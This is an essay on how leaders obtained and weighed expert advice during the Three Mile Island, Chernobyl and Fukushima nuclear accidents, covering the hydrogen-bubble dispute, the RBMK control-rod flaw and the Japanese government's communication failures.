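On Friday morning the control room staff released radioactive gas to relieve pressure. A helicopter directly above the exhaust stack measured 1,200 millirems an hour. The permitted dose for a member of the public was 500 millirems a year, so anyone breathing that air would have passed the annual limit in 25 minutes. But no member of the public was there, and the reading at the edge of the site was 14 millirems an hour.

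By coincidence, an NRC official near Washington had just made a rough calculation of the dose at the plant's north gate, using a mistaken report that the release would be continuous. He also got 1,200. When news of the helicopter reading arrived moments later, his colleagues assumed it had been taken outside the plant and took it as confirmation. They agreed to recommend an evacuation without checking with their own people at the site. Harold Denton, the head of the NRC's reactor regulation office, was among those who agreed.

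Harold Collins, an NRC official, passed the advice to Pennsylvania's emergency agency, suggesting that people leave the area up to ten miles downwind. Governor Richard Thornburgh refused to order an evacuation, mainly because he had never heard of Collins, but also because he knew that moving so many people could kill some of them. This was about as much checking as a non-specialist could do in a few minutes, and it worked. Thornburgh telephoned the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, who admitted he knew no more than Thornburgh did. Around midday, after another call with Hendrie, Thornburgh advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, as a precaution against further releases.

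Carter had heard about the 1,200 millirems from his national security adviser. He too telephoned Hendrie, and asked him to send the best expert in the country to the plant. Hendrie offered Denton or one of his senior staff, and Carter insisted on Denton. Carter then promised Thornburgh "the best man available" as his personal representative. Neither Carter nor Thornburgh knew that Denton had supported the evacuation advice two hours earlier.

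### Denton at the plant

Denton landed in a cornfield by the plant at about two that afternoon. Within hours he had a red telephone connected directly to the White House switchboard, and other dedicated lines linked the site to the NRC and the governor. After talking to the engineers, he decided the reactor was stable and much less dangerous than he had believed that morning. He told Carter that the core was badly damaged. That evening he told Thornburgh that a meltdown was unlikely and that he saw no need for an immediate evacuation.

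Thornburgh was suspicious of anyone from the NRC at first, but according to Walker, Denton won him over with his knowledge of the subject and his frankness. Denton also learned things nobody at headquarters had considered. Farmers would not leave their animals, for example, and the state could not easily evacuate only the area downwind, because its plans covered full circles around the plant.

The White House put great weight on Denton's judgment. On Saturday Joseph Califano, the health secretary, urged it to consider recommending an immediate evacuation unless the NRC could give firm assurances about the reactor. Jack Watson, the aide coordinating the federal response, did not pass this on to Carter. Watson feared that an evacuation might cause deaths and injuries, and he trusted Denton, partly because Denton admitted what he did not know. Snow worried about this kind of filtering, although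 here it was done by Watson rather than Denton.

### The hydrogen bubble

By Thursday evening, engineers had realised that about a thousand cubic feet of gas was trapped at the top of the pressure vessel, the steel container around the core. It was mostly hydrogen. The fuel sat in tubes of zirconium alloy, and very hot zirconium takes the oxygen out of steam and leaves hydrogen behind:

$$\text{Zr} + 2\,\text{H}_2\text{O} \rightarrow \text{ZrO}_2 + 2\,\text{H}_2$$

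The first worry was that the bubble would expand if the staff lowered the pressure, and push the cooling water off the core. Hendrie thought an explosion almost impossible, because hydrogen needs oxygen to burn and the vessel contained none. On Friday evening he began to have doubts. Radiation splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, a process called radiolysis:

$$2\,\text{H}_2\text{O} \rightarrow 2\,\text{H}_2 + \text{O}_2$$

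If enough oxygen collected in the bubble, the mixture might ignite and break the vessel, which would make a large release of radiation much more likely. Hendrie did a rough calculation, disliked the result, and asked his staff to look into it. Roger Mattson, an NRC division director who was not an expert in this chemistry, coordinated the work. By Saturday afternoon he had reports from four independent sources that the vessel contained free oxygen. The most influential estimate was that oxygen might build up by up to 1% of the bubble's volume a day, though its author thought 0.1% more likely and zero possible.

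On Sunday morning Mattson and three colleagues agreed that the bubble could burn at 5% oxygen and explode at about 11%. They estimated that oxygen had already reached 5% and was increasing by one percentage point a day. By their figures the bubble could already burn, although they could see nothing that would ignite it.

Stello, who was now at the plant as Denton's deputy, thought they were wrong. Oxygen from radiolysis can recombine with hydrogen to form water again:

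$$2\,\text{H}_2 + \text{O}_2 \rightarrow 2\,\text{H}_2\text{O}$$

Reactors of this type normally run with some hydrogen in their cooling water, which removes oxygen. The damaged reactor had far more hydrogen than usual, so Stello argued that no oxygen could accumulate. A colleague who spent Saturday night on the problem found support for his argument in experiments that Oak Ridge National Laboratory had done about a decade earlier.

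Stello was right. Mattson's group knew about recombination but were unsure how fast it happened. They followed the NRC's habit of assuming the worst, and generally asked outside experts how quickly oxygen would build up and what a fire would do. Stello asked whether there could be any oxygen. By Goldman's reasoning, the agreement among Mattson's four sources was weaker evidence than it looked, because the experts had different employers but were answering a question that assumed oxygen was present. When Mattson asked the same experts Stello's question on Sunday afternoon, they began to change their minds.

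Carter arrived before any of this was settled. Shortly before his helicopter landed at Harrisburg airport, at about one o'clock on Sunday, Mattson and Stello argued in front of Denton, who had to brief the president within minutes. Mattson recalled in an interview with the Kemeny Commission that Stello's position was "I can't prove it yet, but I don't believe it." Denton described both views to Carter and endorsed neither. He could leave the question open because even Mattson did not think the danger was immediate. By three o'clock, after calls to outside experts including some at General Electric and Westinghouse, Mattson accepted that the bubble would not explode.

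At about four o'clock the other NRC commissioners, who were still near Washington, agreed that Thornburgh should advise everyone within two miles to leave. They telephoned Hendrie, who had driven to the plant with Mattson that morning, and he told them the danger did not exist. Without that call, the NRC might have given the governor a second mistaken recommendation in three days.

### What one man at the site could fix

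Denton's location seems to have mattered at least as much as his ability. On Friday morning, while still near Washington, he backed an evacuation because he had misunderstood a number. By that evening he was at the plant and giving good advice, because he could question the engineers and inspect the readings himself. A leader who sends a trusted expert to the scene gets better information, and a direct line to the expert keeps other officials from garbling it.

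The White House wanted Denton to be the only source of news about the reactor, but he could not stop others from speaking. The NRC was an independent agency, and on Saturday Hendrie held a press conference near Washington. That evening the Associated Press reported that the bubble might become explosive, and quoted an unnamed NRC source who said the critical point could come within two days. About 42,000 people left their homes that night and the next day. Denton went before the cameras at eleven on Saturday night and calmed many of those who remained. But he could not settle the underlying dispute, and until that evening neither he nor Stello had grasped how worried their colleagues at headquarters were.

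Relying on Denton also cut other people off from information. The Kemeny Commission found that the state largely stopped giving local officials useful information after he arrived, because the governor's office concentrated on him and the federal agencies. The head of Pennsylvania's emergency agency was no longer invited to the governor's briefings. Officials in Dauphin County, who would have had to carry out an evacuation, grew so frustrated that they threatened to order their own on Sunday morning. The NRC knew by late that afternoon that the bubble could not explode, but it did not tell the public or Thornburgh that it had miscalculated. According to Walker, Denton said on Monday only that the earlier estimate of oxygen production had been "very, very conservative".

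Denton was also not fully independent, because he worked for the agency that had licensed the plant. When Hendrie complained to Thornburgh that Metropolitan Edison was short of technical skill, the governor asked what that implied about the NRC's licensing. There is no sign that this conflict of interest distorted his advice during the emergency, but Denton would have been a poor choice to judge whether the NRC had caused it.

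Carter's background makes the case hard to generalise. He had spent about a year in the navy's nuclear submarine programme, and in 1952 he helped to take apart a damaged reactor at Chalk River in Canada, where he received a year's permitted dose in 89 seconds. He therefore knew that 1,200 millirems an hour was a serious reading, but he could not tell from his training where the helicopter had taken it. On Friday morning he too suggested to Hendrie erring on the side of evacuation. His training was more useful on Sunday, when he could follow an unresolved argument about reactor chemistry and ask sensible questions about it. Churchill would have had to ask Lindemann which side was right. A president without Carter's training would probably have pressed Denton for a single answer, which Denton did not have at one o'clock that afternoon.

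## Advice from the people who built the technology: Chernobyl

Harold Denton worked for the agency that had licensed Three Mile Island, but seven years later Soviet leaders took their advice from the institutes that had designed the reactor at Chernobyl. On 26 April 1986 an explosion wrecked the fourth reactor at the nuclear power station there, in Ukraine. It was an RBMK, a Soviet type in which water ran through tubes in a core of graphite blocks to cool the fuel. The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow had directed the science, and a design bureau under Nikolai Dollezhal had designed the machine. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, and the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, asked these institutes both how to contain the wreck and why the reactor had exploded.

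The scientists worked bravely and, on the whole, sensibly to contain the wrecked reactor, but they were less reliable about the cause of the accident. Both institutes had known since 1983 about a flaw in the control rods that probably contributed to the explosion, and Soviet experts left it out of the account they gave to other countries in August 1986.

### From the explosion to the evacuation

| Time | Event |
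|---|---|
| 26 April, about 1:24 a.m. | The reactor explodes during a test |
| During the night | Gorbachev hears that the reactor is apparently undamaged |
| 9 a.m. | The first specialists fly out |
| 4 p.m. | Members of a government commission follow |
| Late evening | The commission's chairman arrives from Siberia |
| Night of 26–27 April | Moscow hears that the reactor is damaged and radiation is rising sharply |
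| 27 April, afternoon | Buses evacuate Pripyat, the town beside the station |

*From the Diary of Vitaly I Vorotnikov* (1995), by a Politburo member, records how the news reached Gorbachev. The station's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, reported to an official in the party's heavy industry department. The official telephoned Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary responsible for energy, and Dolgikh told Gorbachev that the fire was out and that the reactor had already shut down and was apparently intact. Makukhin, a deputy energy minister, then sent an urgent written report, *Concerning the accident at unit Nº 4 of the Chernobyl AEhS* (1986), on which someone wrote Gorbachev's name. Makukhin wrote that staff were cooling the core and that health officials saw no need to evacuate the town. He too relied on Bryukhanov for his account of the damage, so both accounts Gorbachev received came from the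 same man.

Bryukhanov's radiation figures were badly misleading. In *On the Accident at V. I. Lenin Chernobyl NPP* (1986), he gave the level close to the explosion as "up to 1000" microroentgens a second, which is

$$1{,}000 \times 3{,}600 = 3{,}600{,}000 \text{ microroentgens, or } 3.6 \text{ roentgens, an hour}$$

Two days later Dolgikh told the Politburo that the level near the reactor was 1,000 roentgens, presumably per hour, according to the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986). Without treatment, a dose of about 400 roentgens kills roughly half of the people who receive it. A person would receive that dose in more than four days at the level Bryukhanov reported, and in less than half an hour at Dolgikh's. By most later accounts, the station's ordinary meters could not read above 1,000 microroentgens a second, and near the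 wreck they went off the scale. Bryukhanov did not mention this limit, so nobody in Moscow could tell from his report that his figure was just the maximum his meters could show.

His readings for Pripyat were low and had fallen by seven in the morning, which may explain why the health officials were so relaxed. By 28 April the level in the town was at least 16 times higher. However, in a letter to the party leadership, summarised in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), the journalist Vladimir Gubarev claimed that the radiation situation in the town had been clear within an hour, but that local officials could do nothing without orders from Moscow.

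Bryukhanov also had reason to think the reactor could not explode, because the experts had told everyone it was safe. At a Politburo meeting that July, Gorbachev said the Americans had not started building any nuclear power stations since their 1979 accident. The commission's chairman replied that Soviet officials had believed the safety question was settled, and cited a Kurchatov Institute publication.

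Boris Shcherbina, a deputy prime minister, chaired the commission, and its leading scientist was Valery Legasov, a chemist and deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute. The commission corrected Bryukhanov's account mainly by inspecting the site. The energy minister, Anatoly Majorets, had heard that the fire was out and that the cooling system seemed to have worked, but then he saw the wreckage from a helicopter. Vorotnikov noted that Moscow learned of the damage that night, and the authorities decided on the 27th to evacuate Pripyat. Most of its 45,000 residents left about a day and a half after the explosion.

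Even then the Politburo learned the truth in stages. On 28 April Dolgikh passed on the specialists' theory that hydrogen had exploded in a tank beneath the reactor, and said that all the work had followed regulations. Gorbachev called the theory guesswork and asked, "Don't we have planned measures?" The next day, according to *Politburo Session Notes from the Diary of Vitaly I Vorotnikov* (1986), Dolgikh reported that the reactor was "practically destroyed".

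### Five thousand tons from the air

On its first evening the commission decided to smother the reactor with materials dropped from the air. Alexander Borovoy, a Kurchatov physicist who spent much of the next two decades working on the ruins, explains what each material was for in *E. P. Velikhov in Chernobyl* (2026). Boron would absorb neutrons and keep the chain reaction from restarting. Sand and clay would filter the smoke. Dolomite would break down in the heat and release carbon dioxide, which would starve the burning graphite of oxygen, and lead would melt and soak up heat. In his taped memoirs, translated as *Tape 4 Side B* (2020), Legasov said that dolomite and lead were added because sand also insulates and could have made the fuel hotter.

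By 10 May pilots had flown more than 1,800 missions and dropped about 5,000 tons of material, nearly half of it lead. The release of radioactivity had fallen sharply around 6 May, so the operation looked like a success. Legasov expected foreign experts to criticise it that summer, because "everything was done on the fly". He recalled in *Tape 5 Side B* (2020) that, to his surprise, they recommended the measures for future accidents.

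Those experts gave their approval before anyone had looked inside the reactor. Between 1988 and 1990, researchers drilled into the reactor shaft and inserted periscopes and cameras. They found almost none of the dropped material there and none in samples of the solidified fuel. It lay in heaps in the hall above. The reactor's lid had come to rest almost upright over the shaft and may have deflected the sacks, and smoke had hidden the target from the pilots. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) also concluded that hardly any of the material had reached the core. The release probably fell mainly because the molten fuel had spread through the rooms below and hardened. Borovoy argues that the drops still did some good, since boron made the fuel scattered around the hall safer and the sand later shielded workers from radiation. This is plausible, though his institute had helped plan the operation,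 and the pilots had risked their health for a different purpose.

### The danger underneath

Anatoly Aleksandrov, who headed both the Kurchatov Institute and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, warned the Politburo on 29 April that molten fuel could cause a second catastrophe if it reached the pool of water beneath the reactor. At the start of May another of his deputies, Evgeny Velikhov, joined the commission as its scientific adviser. Velikhov worked on fusion and lasers and by his own account had little to do with reactors. He looked into the wreck from a helicopter and saw nothing under the lid where the core should have been. He feared that the fuel would melt through the foundations and contaminate the groundwater and, through it, Kiev's reservoir.

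In many histories of the accident, Velikhov warned of a melt-through and Legasov thought it unlikely, but Borovoy writes that Legasov supported Velikhov. Both versions could be true, because Legasov could have thought a melt-through unlikely and still wanted precautions against it. Gorbachev asked Velikhov whether he would have to evacuate Kiev, a city of more than two million people, and Velikhov could not give him a definite answer until workers had drained the pool.

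Three station employees waded into the radioactive water and opened the valves by hand, which took about 15 minutes. None of them died soon afterwards, contrary to a popular story. Investigators later found solidified fuel in the rooms that had held the water, so the danger Aleksandrov described was real, although nobody can be sure that an explosion would have followed.

The precaution against a melt-through cost far more. Velikhov's colleagues worked around the clock on calculations and laser-heating experiments, but they could not rule out that the fuel would melt through the foundation. The commission considered cooling the ground with liquid nitrogen or pumping special concrete into the pool, then chose to build a water-cooled concrete slab, 30 metres square, under the building. About 4,000 people worked on it, and miners dug a 140-metre tunnel to reach the site. The work finished on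 28 June. The fuel stopped at the foundation and never reached the slab, but building it was a reasonable precaution for a leader whose advisers could not see where the fuel had gone.

The commission was less careful with what it heard about people's health. Around 28 April the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel contacted Velikhov and suggested checking whether children near the station were getting iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid from radioactive iodine. When Velikhov raised this, a deputy health minister and the head of civil defence assured the commission that everyone in the area had them. Borovoy learned from colleagues who had lived in Pripyat and Kiev that their children had received none in the first days, when the tablets would have helped most.

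### A shutdown that raised the power

The builders' conflict of interest mattered most when the Politburo wanted to know why the reactor had exploded. The control rods were much of the reason. A reactor's power depends on how many neutrons go on to split more uranium atoms. In an RBMK, the water absorbs some neutrons, the graphite absorbs fewer, and the upper part of each control rod absorbs many. In a scram, operators press the emergency button, and all the rods should enter the core and stop the reaction.

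Each rod also had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing part. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group that specialists call INSAG-7, explains why this was dangerous:

1. The core was 7 metres tall. When operators raised a rod fully, its graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below.
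2. After a scram the rod moved down at about 0.4 metres a second, so the graphite took roughly three seconds to push the water out of the bottom of the channel.
3. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the lower core sped up. The absorbing part of the rod was still near the top.
4. The extra heat turned more cooling water into steam. Steam also absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the power rose further.

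Engineers call the first three steps the positive scram effect. A single rod could do little harm, but that night the operators had withdrawn nearly all of them. Later calculations showed that a scram cut the reaction strongly from the start if the core held the equivalent of 30 rods, but sped it up for the first eight seconds if the core held the equivalent of seven. Shcherbina's commission found that the operators had been running the test with the equivalent of six to eight.

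Soviet physicists had measured the effect in late 1983 while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded. The Kurchatov Institute warned that the effect was extremely dangerous and that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The proposals that followed included redesigned rods and, until those were ready, a limit on how many rods operators could withdraw. The design bureau told other stations that it would restrict withdrawals, but it never did. Apparently most of the people involved thought the dangerous conditions would never occur.

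The reactor's builders knew about its flaw, and some had put it in writing. No one else in the Soviet system had both the knowledge and the authority to make them fix it. Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which had developed the reactor. This was an extreme form of the regulatory capture that later contributed to the Fukushima disaster.

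### The Politburo hears both sides

Shcherbina presented his commission's findings on 3 July. According to the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986), he ranked the operators' mistakes first among the causes. But he also described serious design flaws, including rods that could increase the reaction when they first entered the core, and called RBMK reactors "potentially dangerous". Savranskaya (2020) points out in *Top Secret Chernobyl* that the Soviet leadership therefore knew in July 1986 that the design was partly at fault.

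The argument that followed was at least as informative as the report. The Energy Ministry, which ran the station, had good reason to blame the design, and the Ministry of Medium Machine Building had good reason to blame the staff. Alexander Meshkov, first deputy minister of Medium Machine Building, insisted that the reactor was safe if operators followed the rules. Gorbachev asked why, if so, Meshkov had signed a document calling for an end to its production, and got no clear answer. Gennady Shasharin of the Energy Ministry admitted that he had known the reactor was unreliable. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986) quotes him as adding, "But you will not find it in the papers," which he blamed on resistance from Aleksandrov and the Academy of Sciences. Legasov told the Politburo that the reactor failed to meet safety requirements and accepted some of the blame,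 but said that one could not call it a bad machine.

Nikolai Ryzhkov, the prime minister, compared the session to a street fight, and Gorbachev condemned the squabbling. Yet the quarrel helped Gorbachev, who could not check the physics himself. The two ministries had opposing interests, so each had a reason to reveal what the other would rather hide. Gorbachev concluded that the staff had caused the accident but that the reactor's design had made it so large, and he blamed a monopoly in science and industry. He wanted to expel Bryukhanov from the party and dismiss a deputy director of the design bureau, but he proposed only telling Aleksandrov that he shared the blame.

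### What the Soviet experts told Vienna

During the same meeting, Majorets asked whether they should now "present lies to the IAEA". Gorbachev replied that no interest could justify hiding the truth. But in Vienna that August, Soviet experts attributed the accident to an extremely improbable series of violations by the operators. Soviet authorities also acknowledged that steam in the core could cause a surge of power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. They left out the flaw in the rods, although reports to the government commission had identified defects in the design by early June.

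The IAEA's advisory group found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not try to develop another. The group included members from outside the Soviet Union, but it depended on Soviet data, so its agreement was much weaker evidence than an independent second opinion. The correction began when other analysts tried to reproduce the power surge the Soviet experts had described. Some found that steam alone could not easily account for it, and Western analysts suggested that the control rods had added to it. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987.

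In 1992, INSAG-7 shifted some of the blame away from the operators. The group had learned that several of their supposed violations had broken no rule. For example, nothing prohibited running the reactor below 700 megawatts, and the rules let the chief engineer authorise switching off the emergency cooling system. The group now thought the emergency shutdown had probably been a decisive factor in the accident, though it could not be certain, and it called the failure to fix a known defect "reprehensible". It still faulted the operators for leaving too few rods in the core and for changing the test procedure on the spot when they could not reach the planned power level.

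Much of the new evidence came from a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, who had worked at Chernobyl and may have sympathised with its staff. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, disputed even the revised account in INSAG-7, which suggested that slowing pumps had helped to start the surge. He argued in a reply in Nuclear Engineering International that water flow had fallen by only 10% in 36 seconds and that the automatic controls had coped. If he was right, the rods were more to blame, but he had his own reputation to defend.

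### Nobody else knew the reactor

Gorbachev could hardly have avoided consulting the people who built the reactor. The Soviet Union was the only country that used this kind of reactor to generate electricity, and foreign specialists had little information about it before the Vienna meeting. The people who found the flaw in the control rods were also insiders. Without the Kurchatov Institute, Gorbachev would not have had Aleksandrov's warning about the pool or the calculations behind the slab.

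The institute's interests also affected its advice on the emergency differently from its advice on the cause. Its scientists had little to gain from playing down the danger to Kiev, and they planned for an outcome worse than the one that occurred. But an honest answer about the cause threatened their reputations and those of their superiors. This suggests relying on the builders to control a damaged machine while asking someone else to investigate why it failed. The investigation could not wait for the emergency to end, because other RBMK reactors were still running with the same kind of control rods.

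A leader could still have learned from the engineers' actions that the operators might not be solely to blame. Less than six weeks after the explosion, the engineers had announced changes to the other reactors, including adding at least 30 neutron absorbers to each core, raising the minimum number of inserted rods from 15 to 30 and keeping most rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. Shteynberg's commission later observed that these changes were inconsistent with blaming only the staff. Gorbachev heard a similar list on 3 July, and he did not need to understand reactor physics to ask why the engineers were changing the rods in every reactor if the operators at one station were to blame.

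## Dependence on the operator and its regulator: Fukushima

On the afternoon of 11 March 2011 a very large earthquake shook north-eastern Japan, and about fifty minutes later a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. Three of its six reactors had been running. The water knocked out most of the plant's electricity, so workers could not cool those reactors properly or read many of their instruments. Over the next four days the fuel in all three melted, and explosions wrecked three reactor buildings.

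Gorbachev could send for the people who designed the Chernobyl reactor, but Naoto Kan, Japan's prime minister, depended on the company that ran the plant and on two public bodies that knew little beyond what the company told them. Kan had studied applied physics and thought he understood nuclear technology better than his ministers did. Within days he had stopped trusting his official advisers, and he began replacing them during the emergency.

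### Three advisers and one telephone line

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) operated the plant. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate expert body chaired by Haruki Madarame, advised the government. *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies* gives the most detailed account of what they told Kan. It is part of the final report of ICANPS, an investigation committee that the cabinet set up that May.

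At about five o'clock on the first afternoon, Kan asked the head of NISA, Nobuaki Terasaka, where the plant's emergency generators were. Terasaka did not know. Kan then asked TEPCO to send someone, and it sent four people under Ichiro Takekuro, a senior executive. They explained that the remaining cooling systems ran on batteries that would last about eight hours, so the company had to restore power before then.

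That was how the plant was supposed to work, but the tsunami had already destroyed the battery supply at Units 1 and 2. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), from parliament's inquiry, reproduced a later TEPCO analysis in which the fuel in Unit 1 began to emerge from the water at about 6:10 that evening and to suffer damage forty minutes later.

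At 5:42 the industry minister, Banri Kaieda, asked Kan to declare a nuclear emergency. Kan asked about the chance of a meltdown, the power of each reactor and the relevant law. The NISA officials could not answer many of his questions and had not brought the legal texts. Kan left for a meeting with other party leaders and approved the declaration at about 6:30. NAIIC concluded that he had not fully understood that the declaration had to come first, and that nobody around him had made this clear.

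At 10:30 that evening, NISA warned Kan's team that the fuel in Unit 2 could overheat and release radioactive material, according to government sources quoted by The Japan Times (2011). But Unit 1 was in much worse condition. Madarame concluded that Unit 1 was the one in danger only at about three in the morning, after hearing that a cooling system in Unit 2 was still working, according to a timetable from his interview, translated by the blog EX-SKF (2014).

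TEPCO had expected to report to NISA and had planned no direct link to the prime minister's office. Takekuro's team depended on mobile phones, which did not work in the government's underground crisis centre. The government's emergency centre near the plant had lost power and most of its communications. TEPCO's president was stranded in western Japan and its chairman was abroad. By Goldman's reasoning, agreement among TEPCO, NISA and Madarame would have given Kan little more evidence than one call from the plant.

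### Hydrogen, and a flight to the plant

By midnight, pressure was building in Unit 1's containment vessel, the sealed structure around the reactor. Everyone agreed that workers should vent it, releasing radioactive steam to keep it from bursting. In an official worst case, people near the plant might receive several sieverts of radiation, a potentially lethal dose, if venting failed (Hiroshima Peace Media Center, *Gov't assumed massive radiation exposure from Fukushima nuclear plant*, 2011). Hours passed without any venting, and nobody told the prime minister's office why.

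At about two in the morning Kan decided to go to the plant and question its superintendent, Masao Yoshida. Yukio Edano, the chief cabinet secretary, warned him that he would face political criticism. Kan replied that so little information was reaching them that somebody had to look. He left by helicopter at about 6:15 with Madarame, arrived at 7:11 and stayed less than an hour.

On the way, they discussed hydrogen. Overheated zirconium was reacting with steam to produce it, as at Three Mile Island. Madarame told Kan that the hydrogen would not explode because nitrogen filled the containment vessel, according to a Yomiuri Shimbun report quoted by Facts and Details, and Kan accepted this. Madarame was right about the vessel, but the hydrogen was leaking through damaged joints into the surrounding building, which contained ordinary air. The building exploded at 3:36 that afternoon, and Kan's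 advisers learned of it from television.

Goshi Hosono, one of Kan's aides, said later that no expert had predicted an explosion in the building, so a second opinion from another Japanese specialist might not have helped. Officials learned quickly from the explosion, and the next day Edano warned that hydrogen might be collecting again and that another explosion was possible (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2011). Unit 3's building exploded the following morning.

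Conditions at the plant explain most of the delay in venting better than Kan's 53-minute visit, which critics blame for it. NAIIC described workers trying to set up the vent by torchlight, with diagrams missing from the manual and radiation rising around them. It also found that Kan's flight took up the time of Yoshida's staff and confused the chain of command. The flight was also a poor way to get information. Kan could have sent an engineer, as Carter sent Denton, and kept that person at the plant. According to ICANPS, he did not consider sending a minister because he thought none of them knew enough.

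### "Not ruled out"

That evening Kan had another misunderstanding with Madarame. Fresh water for cooling Unit 1 was running out, and Kaieda ordered TEPCO to use seawater. Kan asked whether seawater could cause recriticality, a restart of the nuclear chain reaction. Madarame later remembered telling him not to worry much about it. Everyone else the government inquiry questioned remembered that Madarame had not ruled it out, according to ICANPS's *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*. Kan took him to mean that it might happen, and a senior NISA official who was in the room said nothing.

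Both memories could be accurate, because an engineer may decline to rule out something extremely unlikely. Madarame needed to give a rough probability of recriticality and say whether it was a reason to wait. He did neither, and ministers went over the decision again. The possibility of recriticality was also one reason they widened the evacuation zone to 20 kilometres.

Yoshida started pumping seawater at 7:04 without knowing about the discussion. Takekuro told TEPCO that Kan had not yet approved injecting seawater, and headquarters, guessing at what the prime minister wanted, ordered Yoshida to stop. Yoshida ignored the order. Some newspapers later reported that Kan had halted the pumping, but *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), a comparison of the four main inquiries, points out that Kan did not know the pumping had begun.

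### The forecasts in the basement

Japan had built a computer system, SPEEDI, to forecast where radioactive material would travel. It combined weather and terrain data with an estimate of how much material a damaged plant was releasing. The estimate was supposed to come automatically from instruments at the plant, but the data link failed. One relay device had no backup battery because a contractor's cable was too short four months earlier and TEPCO had never finished the job. A government data line also failed, so the data would not have reached SPEEDI even with a longer cable.

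Operators instead assumed that the plant was releasing one becquerel an hour, a minute amount of radioactivity. The resulting maps could not predict doses, but they showed which way the plume would go. NISA also ran 45 forecasts using guesses about the real release. Just after 1:30 a.m. on 12 March, it sent results to the prime minister's office with a note that they were unreliable. ICANPS found that neither NISA nor the cabinet staff who received the results mentioned them to Kan.

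Investigators later compared the one-becquerel forecasts with the government's orders:

| Order | Instruction | Where the plume would go next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 9:23 p.m. | Evacuate within 3 km | Out to sea |
| 12 March, 5:44 a.m. | Evacuate within 10 km | Out to sea until noon, then south, west and north |
| 12 March, 6:25 p.m. | Evacuate within 20 km | Briefly north, then mostly out to sea |
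| 15 March, 11 a.m. | Stay indoors from 20 to 30 km | South-west, then west to north-west from 1 p.m. until 2 a.m. |

For much of the first four days the forecasts would have changed little, because the wind was blowing towards the Pacific. They mattered most on 15 March, after Unit 2 began releasing massive amounts of radioactive material. Many people from Minamisoma, a city to the north, drove to Iitate and Kawamata, north-west of the plant. Those who left at about three that afternoon were probably travelling in the same direction as the plume.

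ICANPS thought the SPEEDI maps could have helped officials choose a direction for evacuation, while NAIIC said they were not accurate or reliable enough for drawing evacuation zones. Both can be right, since a leader who knows only the wind direction can still tell people which road to avoid. NISA's warning about reliability was honest, but it seems to have led the staff to discard the part of the forecast they could have used.

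Later the safety commission found a way to estimate the missing number. It compared radiation measured outdoors with what SPEEDI had calculated for the same place:

$$\text{release per hour} = 1 \text{ becquerel} \times \frac{\text{measured dose rate}}{\text{dose rate calculated for 1 becquerel an hour}}$$

An estimate made with this method on 23 March indicated that infants in some places outside the evacuation zone could have received thyroid doses above 100 millisieverts, the level at which Japan's guidelines called for iodine tablets. Madarame took the estimate to Kan's office. Kan and a group of experts decided that it was too high because it assumed children had been outdoors 24 hours a day, and they ordered thyroid measurements instead of widening the zone at once. None of the children measured was above the screening level. The commission published its estimate on the night of 23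 March, but the government did not release the rest of the SPEEDI results until late April and early May.

### Who would stay at the plant

On the night of 14 March, Unit 2 was deteriorating, and Yoshida considered sending away everyone except the people he needed to control the reactors. TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, telephoned Terasaka, Kaieda and Edano to ask for approval to withdraw staff if things got worse. He did not say that anyone would remain.

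Terasaka thought Shimizu meant some of the workers, but Kaieda and Edano thought he meant all of them. If everyone left, the reactors and fuel pools would go without cooling, and radiation might then force workers to abandon a second nuclear plant a few miles away. Ministers discussed this until about three in the morning without clearly understanding what was happening at Unit 2. Then they woke Kan, who immediately refused to allow a withdrawal. An hour later he asked Shimizu directly whether TEPCO intended to withdraw, and Shimizu answered, "That's not what we're thinking."

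TEPCO's recorded video conferences contain evidence for both readings. One executive asked when "all the people" would leave the site, and Shimizu said that the company had not yet decided on the "final evacuation". But staff spent the night arranging fire engines and planning to connect power cables over the next two days, which they would have had little reason to do if they were about to abandon the plant. ICANPS could not confirm that TEPCO had considered a full withdrawal, and could not fully explain the misunderstanding. NAIIC went further and found no evidence of a plan to withdraw everyone. Later that morning about 650 people left and about 70 stayed, which fits Yoshida's account.

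The partial withdrawal seems much more likely. Kan still had to take the possibility of a full withdrawal seriously, given what his ministers told him. But those ministers had spent hours discussing a question that Yoshida could have answered. Kan, Edano and Hosono had all telephoned him during the crisis, so they could have asked how many people he planned to keep at the plant.

At about half past five Kan went to TEPCO's headquarters and told its executives that withdrawal was not an option when Japan's survival was at stake. He set up a joint headquarters there, with himself in charge and Kaieda and Shimizu as deputies. Shimizu had agreed to it, so Kan did not need to use his emergency powers. NAIIC called the arrangement "unfathomable" and worried that it let TEPCO hand over its responsibilities. But TEPCO's headquarters had a live video link to the plant that nobody had connected to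 the government's system. By moving officials into the building, Kan gave them access to the link, which his office had lacked for four days.

### Kan's own advisers

Kan had already begun to replace the people who briefed him. On 13 March, after his office asked for officials who could explain things precisely, the industry ministry brought in Masaya Yasui from its energy conservation department. Yasui took over from NISA's senior staff at the meetings in Kan's office. Engineers from the reactor manufacturers also attended these meetings.

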